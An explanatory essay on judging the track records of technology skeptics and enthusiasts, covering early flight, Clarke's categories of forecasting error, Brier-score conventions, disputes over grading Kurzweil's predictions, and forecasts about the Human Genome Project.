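# Technology skeptics and enthusiasts: scoring their forecasts, from genomics to AI

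## What skeptics and enthusiasts disagree about

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods will be able to do, when people will use them, and what will change as a result. Scientists, engineers, company founders and journalists all make such forecasts, and they have argued over particular inventions for well over a century. Here, a *skeptic* is someone who confidently forecast that a stated result would not come by a stated or implied date, and an *enthusiast* is someone who confidently forecast that it would. The labels apply to individual forecasts, so the same person can be a skeptic in one and an enthusiast in another.

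Powered flight is a convenient early example because skeptics and enthusiasts published in the same American magazine, *McClure's*. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unpiloted steam-driven aircraft over the Potomac River in 1896. Alexander Graham Bell watched and, according to The Science Bookstore, thought that nobody present could doubt that mechanical flight was practicable. Langley wrote his own article on the flights, which The Science Bookstore dates to June 1897. He left commercial development to others and wrote that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (excerpted in Library of America, 2013).

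In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that it probably was not. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), which puts larger machines at a disadvantage. With existing materials, he expected the first successful flyer to "carry nothing heavier than an insect." He thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force," and that even then the machine would lift only its owner and would hardly get him from Boston to New York faster or more cheaply than the train.

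The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without a new force or a new metal. Newcomb had correctly used geometry to show that flight gets harder as a machine gets larger, but this doesn't establish the size at which flight becomes impossible. He gave no calculation for putting that limit near the weight of an insect, and he did not mention Langley's machines, which were much heavier than insects and had flown five years before he wrote.

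Langley's forecast is harder to grade, because he never got a piloted machine of his own into the air and "soon" is too vague to test. In 1911, after a flier named Atwood travelled from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) asked what Newcomb would have said. The article predicted that airplanes would be used for transport where speed matters more than cost. That is a much narrower use than a universal highway, and it suggests that Newcomb was still right about cheapness in 1911, although he had been wrong about flight.

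### Three kinds of claim

Much of the confusion between skeptics and enthusiasts comes from mixing up three kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is a forecast that something can be done at all, or at a stated level of performance, under test conditions. A *deployment claim* is a forecast that something will be in wide, paid or routine use. A *consequence claim* is a forecast of what the technology will do to health, jobs, prices or society.

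In a hypothetical example, a strawberry grower forecasts in 2020 that a robot will pick a test row as fast as a trained worker by 2025, that robots will pick half the national crop by 2030, and that strawberries will then cost half as much. Her neighbour denies all three claims. The robot matches the worker in 2024, but in 2030 robots pick only 4% of the crop because they work poorly in mud and on slopes, and the shop price has hardly changed. The grower was right about capability but wrong about deployment and consequences, while her neighbour was wrong only about capability, so both can point to something they got right. Even if robots had picked the whole crop, the price might still not have halved, because picking is only part of what shoppers pay for.

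Skeptics and enthusiasts sometimes agree on what a technology can do and disagree only about its deployment. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published in *Wired* magazine, records the first wagers registered with the Long Bets Foundation, a project for holding forecasters to public, dated bets. In one of them, Craig Mundie, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, bet that airline passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. Eric Schmidt, then head of Google and a pilot himself, bet against it. Both men agreed that aircraft could already take off, cruise and land on their own, so a demonstration flight could not settle their disagreement. Schmidt was concerned about engine failures on takeoff and last-minute changes from air-traffic controllers, and he thought the regulator would need at least 50 years to certify pilotless passenger planes.

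In another wager from the same set, Jason Epstein, a former editorial director of Random House, forecast that by 2010 more than half of all books sold worldwide would be printed on demand at the point of sale. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer, took the other side and was right. But Baer and colleagues also printed his reason, which was that half of books would be delivered electronically by 2010. That didn't happen either. Cerf was skeptical of print on demand because he was enthusiastic about electronic books, and one of his two forecasts was correct.

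Routine use of a technology can come long after a working demonstration. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has spent years grading his own dated forecasts, argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse different time scales and so get their dates badly wrong. He estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years, and sometimes more, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, with deployment taking further time. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he describes a contribution he made forty years earlier to a field now used in drones and mobile robots, which took about thirty years to start becoming practical. One person's experience doesn't establish a general rate, but it shows how someone could see a successful demonstration, forecast products within five years, and be wrong by decades without having misjudged the science.

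People can accept that a device works and still fail to foresee its consequences. In a talk in about 1970, the British science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke told a story about the chief engineer of the British post office, who was asked whether the telephone had any use in England and replied that the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer did not doubt that the telephone could carry a voice, but he saw it as a substitute for messengers and missed what it would do to business and social life. Clarke's other example was the early motor car, which critics expected to be of limited use because there were no roads outside the cities. They were right about the roads but did not foresee that the car would lead people to build them.

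### Clarke's two failures

Clarke had tried to explain expert error more systematically some years earlier in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which sorts mistaken dismissals into two kinds.

A *failure of nerve* occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what they imply. Clarke's best example is a 1926 paper by Professor A. W. Bickerton on shooting a projectile at the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter moving at escape velocity, about 7 miles a second, has 15,180 calories of energy. A gram of nitroglycerin yields less than 1,500. He reasoned that the explosive could not lift even itself out of the Earth's gravity, so the proposal was "basically impossible." His arithmetic was correct, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. It can burn close to the ground if it passes its energy to the payload, so the tenfold shortfall means only that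 the launcher needs at least ten pounds of explosive for each pound delivered. A Soviet rocket put half a ton on the Moon 33 years after the paper.

Clarke found the same pattern in a 1941 paper by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated that a round trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for every pound carried. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel countering gravity near the ground. The Smithsonian had already published better assumptions in a paper by the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard.

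In a *failure of imagination*, which Clarke thought less blameworthy, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they give off, proved him wrong within a few decades. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who hoped to tap its energy. He died in 1937, and the first nuclear chain reaction ran in Chicago five years later. He had not allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, which uranium fission turned out to be.

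A careful outsider could have caught Campbell's error in 1941 by reading Goddard, but nobody could have caught Comte's that way, because the fact that proved him wrong had not been discovered. Forecasters can protect themselves against undiscovered facts only by estimating roughly how often such facts rescue projects that look hopeless.

Clarke's First Law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong." That is a claim about a proportion, but Clarke counted only the failures and left out correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual motion, which make poor anecdotes. Newcomb had raised this objection in 1901. He cited squaring the circle, which mathematicians pursued for thousands of years before proving it impossible, and an attempt funded by Congress to make rain over Texas with dynamite.

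Some of Clarke's cases are also less clear than he made them. He included testimony by Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, in what he called the greatest failure of nerve in history. Bush told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years." The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in 1957, and twelve years is arguably many years. Bush also said "a very long period of time," which looks worse, but neither phrase gives a date, so a reader could justify almost any score.

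### The complaint against promoters

The opposite complaint is that people selling a technology always promise it too early. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik, in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (2026), wrote of "sometimes outlandishly exaggerated predictions and promises" about self-driving cars, human-like robots and chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, objected in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* to forecasts that AI would soon be doing Nobel-calibre science, which he considered much harder than driving. He called such forecasts make-believe and predicted that it would not happen the next year. Professional futurists have scored badly when their forecasts were checked. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded several of them and put the physicist and popularizer Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy.

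In a talk from about 1970, Clarke predicted ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001. He also expected that within ten years a home console with a screen, camera, keyboard and printed output would connect anyone to anyone. Ordinary households did get such a device, but it took closer to thirty years. He thought the console would doom the city, since people would no longer need to gather in one place to do business, but that has not happened so far.

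Clarke's general rule does not help with dates either. He held that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice "if it is desired greatly enough." No outcome could count against that, because a technology that has not arrived may not have been wanted enough yet.

### A hypothesis to test

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made both complaints in a short 2014 post, *Futurism's Track Record*. After collecting many old predictions, he had the impression that elite opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. He thought futurists judge feasibility far better, as long as they respect known physics, but often expect things to happen too early. He also thought that nobody, including futurists, is much good at predicting long-term social consequences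 or which working inventions will sell.

If that is right, a reader should trust enthusiasts on capability, add years to their dates, and discount everyone on consequences. This summary fits Langley, Newcomb and Clarke rather well, but Muehlhauser offered it as an impression and said that a systematic survey would be desirable and expensive. He also judged technologies whose feasibility was still undecided by which way informed opinion was moving. Since more intellectuals believed in human-level AI in 2014 than in 1955, he counted the trend in favour of its early advocates. That may have been a good guess, but it scores a forecast by later opinion, which is one of the things being tested.

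One reader replied to Muehlhauser's post that the worst failures are the things nobody forecast, such as home computers and the web. A scorecard built from recorded forecasts will miss these. Another reader, citing Paul Milo's book on old predictions, reported that most predictions fail whoever makes them, and more often because they are too optimistic than too cautious. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that futurists are good at judging feasibility, unless most of the failed predictions were wrong about dates and uses. Scoring claims about feasibility, dates and uses separately would test this.

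The hypothesis would be in doubt if skeptics were right about capability as often as enthusiasts, or if technologies regularly arrived before the dates enthusiasts predicted. Checking this requires scoring rules that set fixed deadlines and written tests of success.

### Reversals, base rates and reference classes

A *reversal* is an outcome that overturned what most experts in the field expected at the time. Heavier-than-air flight may well have been one, but a quotation from one famous skeptic, Newcomb, does not establish that. Newcomb was an astronomer, and Langley and Bell disagreed with him. Clarke wrote that scientists around 1900 were "almost unanimous" against heavier-than-air flight, but he cited no count. Newcomb's position was also odder than the legend suggests. In an October 1903 article, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, he wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely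 see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird (passage collected by Today in Science History).

A *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. If experts declared 50 devices unworkable and 10 of them later worked, the base rate of being wrong is 20%. Much of the dispute between skeptics and enthusiasts is about which reference class to use. Newcomb knew that his critics would bring up philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. He preferred the class of wonders "long sought and never found," such as the squared circle. In 1901 flight belonged to both classes, and it looked likely when judged by the first and hopeless when judged by the second.

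The same argument recurred with rockets. In a 1935 book on space travel, P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers that experts had once thought flight impossible. Clarke recounts that the reviewer for the journal *Nature* called the analogy probably misleading. In hindsight, Cleator chose the better reference class, but the useful question is whether anyone could have known that in 1936. That question comes up again with the choice among reference classes.

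The main evidence comes from six technologies: genome sequencing, protein structure prediction (working out a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence), fusion power, molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things molecule by molecule), self-driving cars and AI. Each has recorded forecasts from named skeptics and enthusiasts, with stated or implied dates. The set avoids Clarke's mistake of including only successes. Some results arrived earlier than most experts expected, some are decades overdue, and some of the machines have not been built.

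Six is still a small sample. If two of six randomly drawn technologies ended in reversals, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval). These six were also not drawn at random. All were prominent enough for people to argue about in print, which leaves out the many proposals that experts correctly ignored. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises the same problem with two favourite examples, flight and nuclear energy. Hand-picked cases can show in detail how a forecast went wrong, but estimating how often forecasts go wrong requires larger samples chosen without regard to outcome.

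## Turning old predictions into comparable scores

Most people come across old predictions in lists of famous mistakes. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, compiled by the technology columnist David Pogue, is typical. It has 19 quotations, not counting one that Pogue disowns. Sixteen dismiss something that went on to succeed, such as the telephone, television, the Internet and Apple, which is the target of nine. The other three are failed promises by Bill Gates. A reader could easily conclude that skeptics make most of the mistakes, and Pogue encourages that conclusion by warning that forecasters look especially foolish when they say something won't happen.

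### What the lists leave out

The list can't support that conclusion, because only wrong forecasts could get onto it. Suppose skeptics dismissed 1,000 inventions and were right about 950, while enthusiasts promised another 1,000 and were right about 100. An editor would have 50 wrong dismissals and 900 wrong promises to choose from. The wrong dismissals would still make better reading, because everyone has heard of inventions like the telephone, while failed promises are often about things people have forgotten. In 1987 Gates said OS/2 was destined to be the most important operating system of all time. Pogue's entire comment is "OS what?" Anyone who doubted OS/2 in 1987 was right, but an editor has no reason to print a correct doubt about a forgotten product.

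Lists of successful forecasts have the same flaw. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works are purely anecdotal. People who think it works tend to list a few old forecasts that look prescient in hindsight.

The quotations are often unreliable. Pogue disowns only one, Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, for which he found no evidence. Pogue cites no document for the claim by Thomas Watson of IBM that there was a world market for maybe five computers, and that claim describes the market in 1943 and has no deadline. Clarke's story about the messenger boys turns up again with a name (Sir William Preece) and a year (1876), but still no source. Pogue gives 1996 as the date of a book's verdict that Steve Jobs had only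 paused Apple's decline, but he also says Jobs returned to run the company in September 1997. Researchers also use poorly documented quotations. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) introduce their classification of predictions with a Boeing engineer's "There will never be a bigger plane built," and give no name, date or source.

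### From quotation to score

Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but could learn little from them. They were often worded too vaguely to judge, and the facts needed to check them could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. In most cases he had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether they had been easy or hard to get right.

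A fixed procedure removes some of these problems. One of Gates's failed promises, from the 2004 World Economic Forum, can illustrate the procedure: "Two years from now, spam will be solved."

1. Gather forecasts by a rule fixed beforehand. The rule states whose forecasts count, from which sources and years, and the grader then takes everything that qualifies. For Gates it might be every dated forecast in his speeches from 2000 to 2005. Holden Karnofsky, in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, wanted thoughtful people who weren't famous for having been right, so he chose three well-known science-fiction writers. (Fame may still favour writers whose imagined futures held up.) The spam forecast comes from a list of blunders, so it can illustrate the method but can't count towards anyone's record.

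2. Trace each forecast to its original text. This means checking the speaker, the date, the exact words and the sentences around them. In 1949 Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. That looks like a forecast of any spaceflight at all, until one reads the surrounding passage, which is about elderly people retiring to the Moon.

3. Write the resolution criteria, preferably before looking up the outcome. "Solved" could mean that spam no longer reaches people's inboxes, or that spammers have stopped sending it. Pogue counts Gates as wrong because spam made up over 90% of all email sent, but good filters could clean up inboxes without changing that figure. He also used a figure from some time after the 2006 deadline. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could prove false. They warn against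 stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own, two tricks they trace to Schopenhauer.

4. Assign a probability. Gates gave none, so the grader needs a standard conversion, and his flat "will be" counts as 90%.

5. Score it. If spam was unsolved in 2006 by the chosen test, Gates gets 0.81, and if it was solved he gets 0.01.

6. Compare the result with a simple baseline. Someone who says 50% to every question scores 0.25. A tougher baseline is to forecast that nothing much will change. The baseline may use only information available when the forecaster spoke.

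Checks by outsiders help with the second and third steps. Arb Research, which graded the three writers' forecasts for Karnofsky, offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their feedback, according to his blog, Cold Takes.

A prediction that something will happen "soon" can't be scored because it has no deadline. A prediction of "never" without a deadline is worse, because it can be proved wrong but not right. In 1961 T. A. M. Craven, a US communications regulator, saw practically no chance that satellites would improve telephone or television service inside the country. He set no deadline, so no amount of time could have proved him right. Forecasts of both types belong in the record without a score.

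Some forecasts can also be scored before their deadline. If someone predicts in 2020 that something won't happen before 2040, and it happens in 2026, the forecast has already failed. If the forecast is correct, nobody can confirm it until 2040. A tally made in 2026 would therefore count skeptics' failures before their successes, and the reverse for enthusiasts, so early results need to be labeled as early.

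### Brier and log scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the mean across all forecasts, and lower is better. The score is the same whether the question is if an event will happen or if it won't. For example, Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote in 1995 that the Internet would collapse in 1996. Treating his prediction as a 90% chance of collapse or a 10% chance of survival gives the same score, 0.81.

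Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their real opinion. If an event truly has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot control it. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for misjudging the event's probability, and it is zero only when p equals q.

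The log score uses logarithms instead of squares:

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happened, or −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Lower is again better, and honesty is again the best policy. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence.

| Probability given to what actually happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
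| 10% | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.605 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Old forecasts rarely come with numbers, so a grader often has to guess how literally to take words like "impossible". The guess affects the log score more than the Brier score. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it 1% does only slightly worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 10%, but twice as badly on the log score. If the grader took "impossible" to mean 0%, a single mistake would give the forecaster an infinite log score that no later forecasts could bring down. The Brier score is safer for that reason, and all scores from here on are Brier scores unless labelled otherwise.

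### The 90/10 convention

From here on, an unhedged "will" counts as 90% and an unhedged "won't" as 10%, so a right call scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. If the forecaster gave a probability, that number is used instead. Hedges without numbers, such as "probably" or "may well", cover too wide a range to convert, so those forecasts can be judged right or wrong but not scored. For example, Pogue's list includes his own 2006 forecast that Apple would "probably never" make a phone.

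If a forecaster is right a fraction h of the time, the mean score under this convention is:

0.01h + 0.81(1 − h) = 0.81 − 0.80h

This score falls below 0.25 only when h is above 0.70. Someone who always sounds sure and is right two times in three therefore does worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The penalty is reasonable because being right two times in three doesn't justify sounding sure.

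The choice of 90% is somewhat arbitrary. If an unhedged "will" counts as c instead, the break-even hit rate is (c + 0.5)/2, which gives 65% for c = 80% and 72.5% for c = 95%. Forecasters who never hedge rank in the same order for any c above 50%, because the mean score falls in a straight line as the hit rate rises.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tries to grade old predictions automatically with language models, and argues that Brier scores are inappropriate for such texts. He has a point, because when someone never gave a number, the grader supplies the probability and the mean score contains no information beyond the hit rate. Converting these predictions into Brier scores is still useful for comparing the people who made them with forecasters who did give numbers, and with baselines.

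### The timing asymmetry

Suppose a technology arrives in year 30. Every year from 0 to 29, a skeptic says "not within ten years" and an enthusiast says "within ten years." The skeptic is right from year 0 to year 19, and the enthusiast from year 20 to year 29. Their mean scores are:

Skeptic: (20 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 30 = 0.277

Enthusiast: (10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 30 = 0.543

The skeptic scores much better overall but is wrong in each of the last ten years, when someone preparing for the technology would most need a good forecast.

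Neither forecaster showed any skill, since each repeated a single prediction. A third person who forecast 33% every year would have scored 0.222 and beaten both. The skeptic won because the wait was long compared with the ten-year window. If the technology had arrived in year 15, the two scores would have swapped.

The track records are even more misleading just before the technology arrives. By the end of year 29, twenty forecasts from each person have reached their deadlines, and the skeptic has been right every time and the enthusiast wrong every time. Then the technology arrives, and the skeptic's ten open forecasts all turn out to be wrong. A skeptic who keeps saying "not yet" would have the same perfect record whether the technology was one year away or a hundred, so the record alone is very weak evidence about the next ten years.

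Anthology editors make the opposite mistake when they collect quotations from shortly before an invention appeared. Those quotations come from years 20 to 29, when the skeptic scores 0.81 every time.

A forecaster can show skill here by changing their answer at about the right time. Someone who said "not within ten years" until year 14 and "within ten years" from year 15 would have been wrong only five times and scored 0.143. Someone who switched five years too late, in year 25, would have earned the same score. The Brier score doesn't distinguish between these two forecasters, and it treats one year late and fifty years late alike, so it helps to show when each forecast was made and how many years it missed by. Repeated forecasts also add less evidence than their number suggests, because all thirty of the skeptic's forecasts were about the arrival of the same technology.

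### One forecaster, graded from 7% to 86%

Even with a fixed scoring rule, whether a prediction is marked right or wrong depends on the grader. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with many predictions for 2009 and later dates. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, thought the ratings he found online were unsatisfactory and recruited nine volunteers to grade the book's 2009 predictions again. A second group graded them through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil the results* includes both sets of grades. Dan Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

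| Grader | Material | Share right | Mean Brier score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 0.12 |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 0.47 |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% | 0.57 |
| Luu | 59 predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 0.76 |

In the last column, every other verdict, including "cannot decide", counts as wrong. The scores run from 0.01 to 0.81, most of the possible range, so Kurzweil can look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on which grading is cited.

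Part of the gap comes from which predictions were scored. Luu's list covers several periods, and many of its predictions were for 2019. Those seem to have turned out worse than the ones for 2009. When 34 volunteers graded the book's 2019 predictions, about half of their ratings were an outright "false", compared with 32% of the ratings that nine volunteers gave the 2009 predictions.

Kurzweil and Luu disagree even about predictions that appear on both lists. Kurzweil had predicted computers in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He marked this "essentially correct", pointing to book-sized computers and to iPods not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked a shorter version of the prediction wrong, because it joined all four sizes with "and" but only the book-sized computers existed.

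#### Lateness

Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true a year or two late. He defends this with the example of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in conversation. If no computer passed until 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his view of the future would still have been better than that of his critics, who expect such things centuries later or never.

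Giving credit for late predictions is a fair way to compare two views of the future, but it doesn't measure whether a forecast came true on time. A grader can keep the deadline strict and write "four years late" beside the score. Lateness also explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and that of Armstrong's nine volunteers. Without the 12 late predictions, Kurzweil still gives himself 78%, while the volunteers gave him 42%, even though they counted anything that had come true by 2011.

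#### Existence or common use

Many of the disputed predictions are deployment claims that Kurzweil graded as if they were capability claims. He predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs" by 2009. His evidence included a Spanish-English phone app released in October of that year. He marked the prediction "essentially correct" in his chapter on communication, but marked a very similar one "correct" in the previous chapter, on disabilities.

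He did the same with his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets, although carrying a computer in a pocket is very different from embedding one in clothing. This habit probably explains more of the gap than lateness does, because words such as "commonly", "most" and "routinely" appear throughout the predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also criticizes his predictions as hard to score.

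#### Splitting and joining

Kurzweil often divided one sentence into several predictions. He marked himself correct once for saying that a personal computer would also serve as a phone, and again for saying that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images. He counted the second as correct even though he conceded that most US carriers didn't yet offer mobile video calls.

Splitting a forecast into separate sentences can turn a failure into a half-success. Armstrong's volunteers had to grade Kurzweil's prediction that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" separately from his next sentence, which said that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the intelligent roads he forecast didn't exist.

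Grading the parts of a prediction separately can give a much higher score than requiring all of them to be true. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the parts will average 70% when graded separately, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or 34%. A small comparison on real predictions points the same way. Armstrong first graded ten of the statements and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten put the figure at 10–20%. The reader thought the main reason for the difference was that Armstrong gave credit when most of a prediction held up, while the reader had required every part to be right.

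Splitting can hurt a forecaster too. If three predictions depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, one mistake counts four times. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* described an extreme case in which someone makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

Software can also give inconsistent counts. Spicer asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to extract the predictions from one newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, and it found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. In a representative run, his automated grades agreed with earlier human ones on seven of the ten predictions he could match. A grader has to decide what counts as one prediction before starting and keep to that definition.

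#### Graders and their votes

Kurzweil had a stake in the result because, as IEEE Spectrum noted, his businesses depended on the credibility of his forecasts. One was a training centre that charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. But other futurists also grade themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. He also thought Kurzweil's grades were essentially sound.

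The volunteers may not have known about the newest products, and they could read a vague prediction too harshly as easily as too generously. One commenter suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many grades changed, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about the wording. The Youtopia grades deserve less weight than those of the nine volunteers because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, the Youtopia part of the exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

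The way votes are combined also affects the score. In the grading of the 2019 predictions, 12% of all votes were "true". Luu objected that this is a share of votes, not of predictions. When he averaged the votes for each prediction on the five-point scale, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But an average can only reach either end of the scale when nearly all the graders agree. Averaging also cuts the "false" share from about half of the votes to 32 of the 105 predictions, so it makes Kurzweil look both less right and less wrong. Taking the majority verdict on each prediction would avoid this.

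#### How hard the predictions were

These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil did well. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they concede that this is very difficult to judge in hindsight. Some of the statements marked true were not bold. One was that people in 2009 would not yet consider nanoengineering a practical technology. Another was that China would have become a powerful economic player, and two commenters argued over whether anyone could have doubted that in 1999. One pointed out that China already had the world's seventh-largest economy, and the other replied that many fast-growing countries had stalled and that Japan had once looked unstoppable too.

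Guesses made before the outcome would be a better baseline than people's later sense of what was obvious. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then waiting ten years. Another had already done something similar, reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marking agreement or disagreement in the margins. That commenter promised to check whether the copy was still at home.

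## Genomics: sequencing came early, the medical revolution came late

A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, and sequencing it means reading the order of its chemical letters, called base pairs. The human genome has about 3 billion. In the mid-1980s biologists began to argue over whether to read them all, and they made forecasts about how long the sequencing would take and what doctors could do with the result. Skeptics did badly on the sequencing forecasts and enthusiasts on the medical ones, at least when their forecasts were specific.

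### The hundred-year estimate

Sequencing was very slow at first. According to Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project*, the first sequence from Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard was 24 base pairs long and took two highly competent investigators two years, from 1972 to 1974. Gilbert later shared a Nobel Prize, and by 1986 he was a leading promoter of sequencing the whole human genome.

That June he told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that DNA sequence was accumulating at two million base pairs a year, a rate at which sequencing the human genome would take over a thousand years. He thought it could be done in a hundred years with no special effort, and much faster with a dedicated project of 30,000 person-years, whose cost he put at about $3 billion. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of the history *The Gene Wars*, describes the uproar that followed. The geneticist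 David Botstein won applause after joking that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be in North Dakota.

The best-known skeptical forecast was also that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this estimate to the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and says many agreed, but it doesn't quote him or cite a document. Other accounts describe a different objection. Time magazine reported in 1989 that he had feared the project would absorb money and talent, as the shuttle had in the space program, but that he now supported it. He may have meant, like Gilbert, that sequencing would take 100 years without a special project, in which case he made no forecast about the project. His score below is therefore provisional.

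### How 100 years became 15

*Notes from a Revolution* says that 100 years would have been about right if technology had stayed at its 1985 level. Suppose that's true, so the job is 100 years of work at the starting speed. If throughput doubles every d years, the work done after t years is:

W = (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Setting W to 100 and solving for t gives:

t = d × log₂(1 + 100 ln 2 / d)

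If throughput doubles every 2 years, the job takes 10.3 years. If it doubles every 3.4 years, the job takes 15.0 years.

If throughput keeps growing, the time needed to finish depends little on the size of the job. Doubling the job from 100 to 200 years of work adds only two or three years. Gilbert's rate of two million base pairs a year implies 1,500 years of work, but that would take 18 years if throughput doubled every two years. A forecaster who allowed for growth could have misjudged the size of the job by a factor of 15 and been off by less than a decade.

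A skeptic in 1986 could fairly have asked why sequencing throughput should keep doubling. The evidence for a trend was that measured output had risen from about 12 base pairs a year in Gilbert's laboratory in the early 1970s to two million a year across the whole field. But comparing one laboratory with many overstates how fast the technology itself had improved.

Progress of this kind looks hopelessly slow until near the end. Francis Collins, who directed the US genome institute, reported in his published lecture *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that 15% of the sequence was finished or nearly finished in March 1999. The project had officially started in October 1990. At the average rate up to then, the rest would have taken another 48 years, but it took about four.

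Part of the slow start was deliberate. The planners spent the early years mapping the chromosomes and developing better machines. The institute did not launch a pilot study of large-scale human sequencing until April 1996, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). The pilot was supposed to cover about 3% of the genome in two years.

A sequencing machine in 1989 could read 16,000 base pairs a day, so it would have needed more than 500 years to read the genome once. Collins said in a talk reported by Harvard Magazine (2001) that the project, at full speed, was reading a thousand base pairs a second. At that rate, reading all 3 billion base pairs once takes five weeks, although an accurate sequence requires reading each stretch several times. The increase came from more machines and more money as well as from better technology.

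### "Not worth doing" is a different objection

The project's fiercest opponents mostly attacked its cost and value rather than predicting that it would fail. Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, started a letter campaign in 1990 against what he called "mediocre science, terrible science policy." Utz reports in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea* that 55 people from 33 institutions wrote in, all objecting to its cost. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard, doubted only the need for a project, arguing that individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway, working as they always had. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg complained that so little of the genome codes for proteins that geneticists would be "wading through a sea of drivel."

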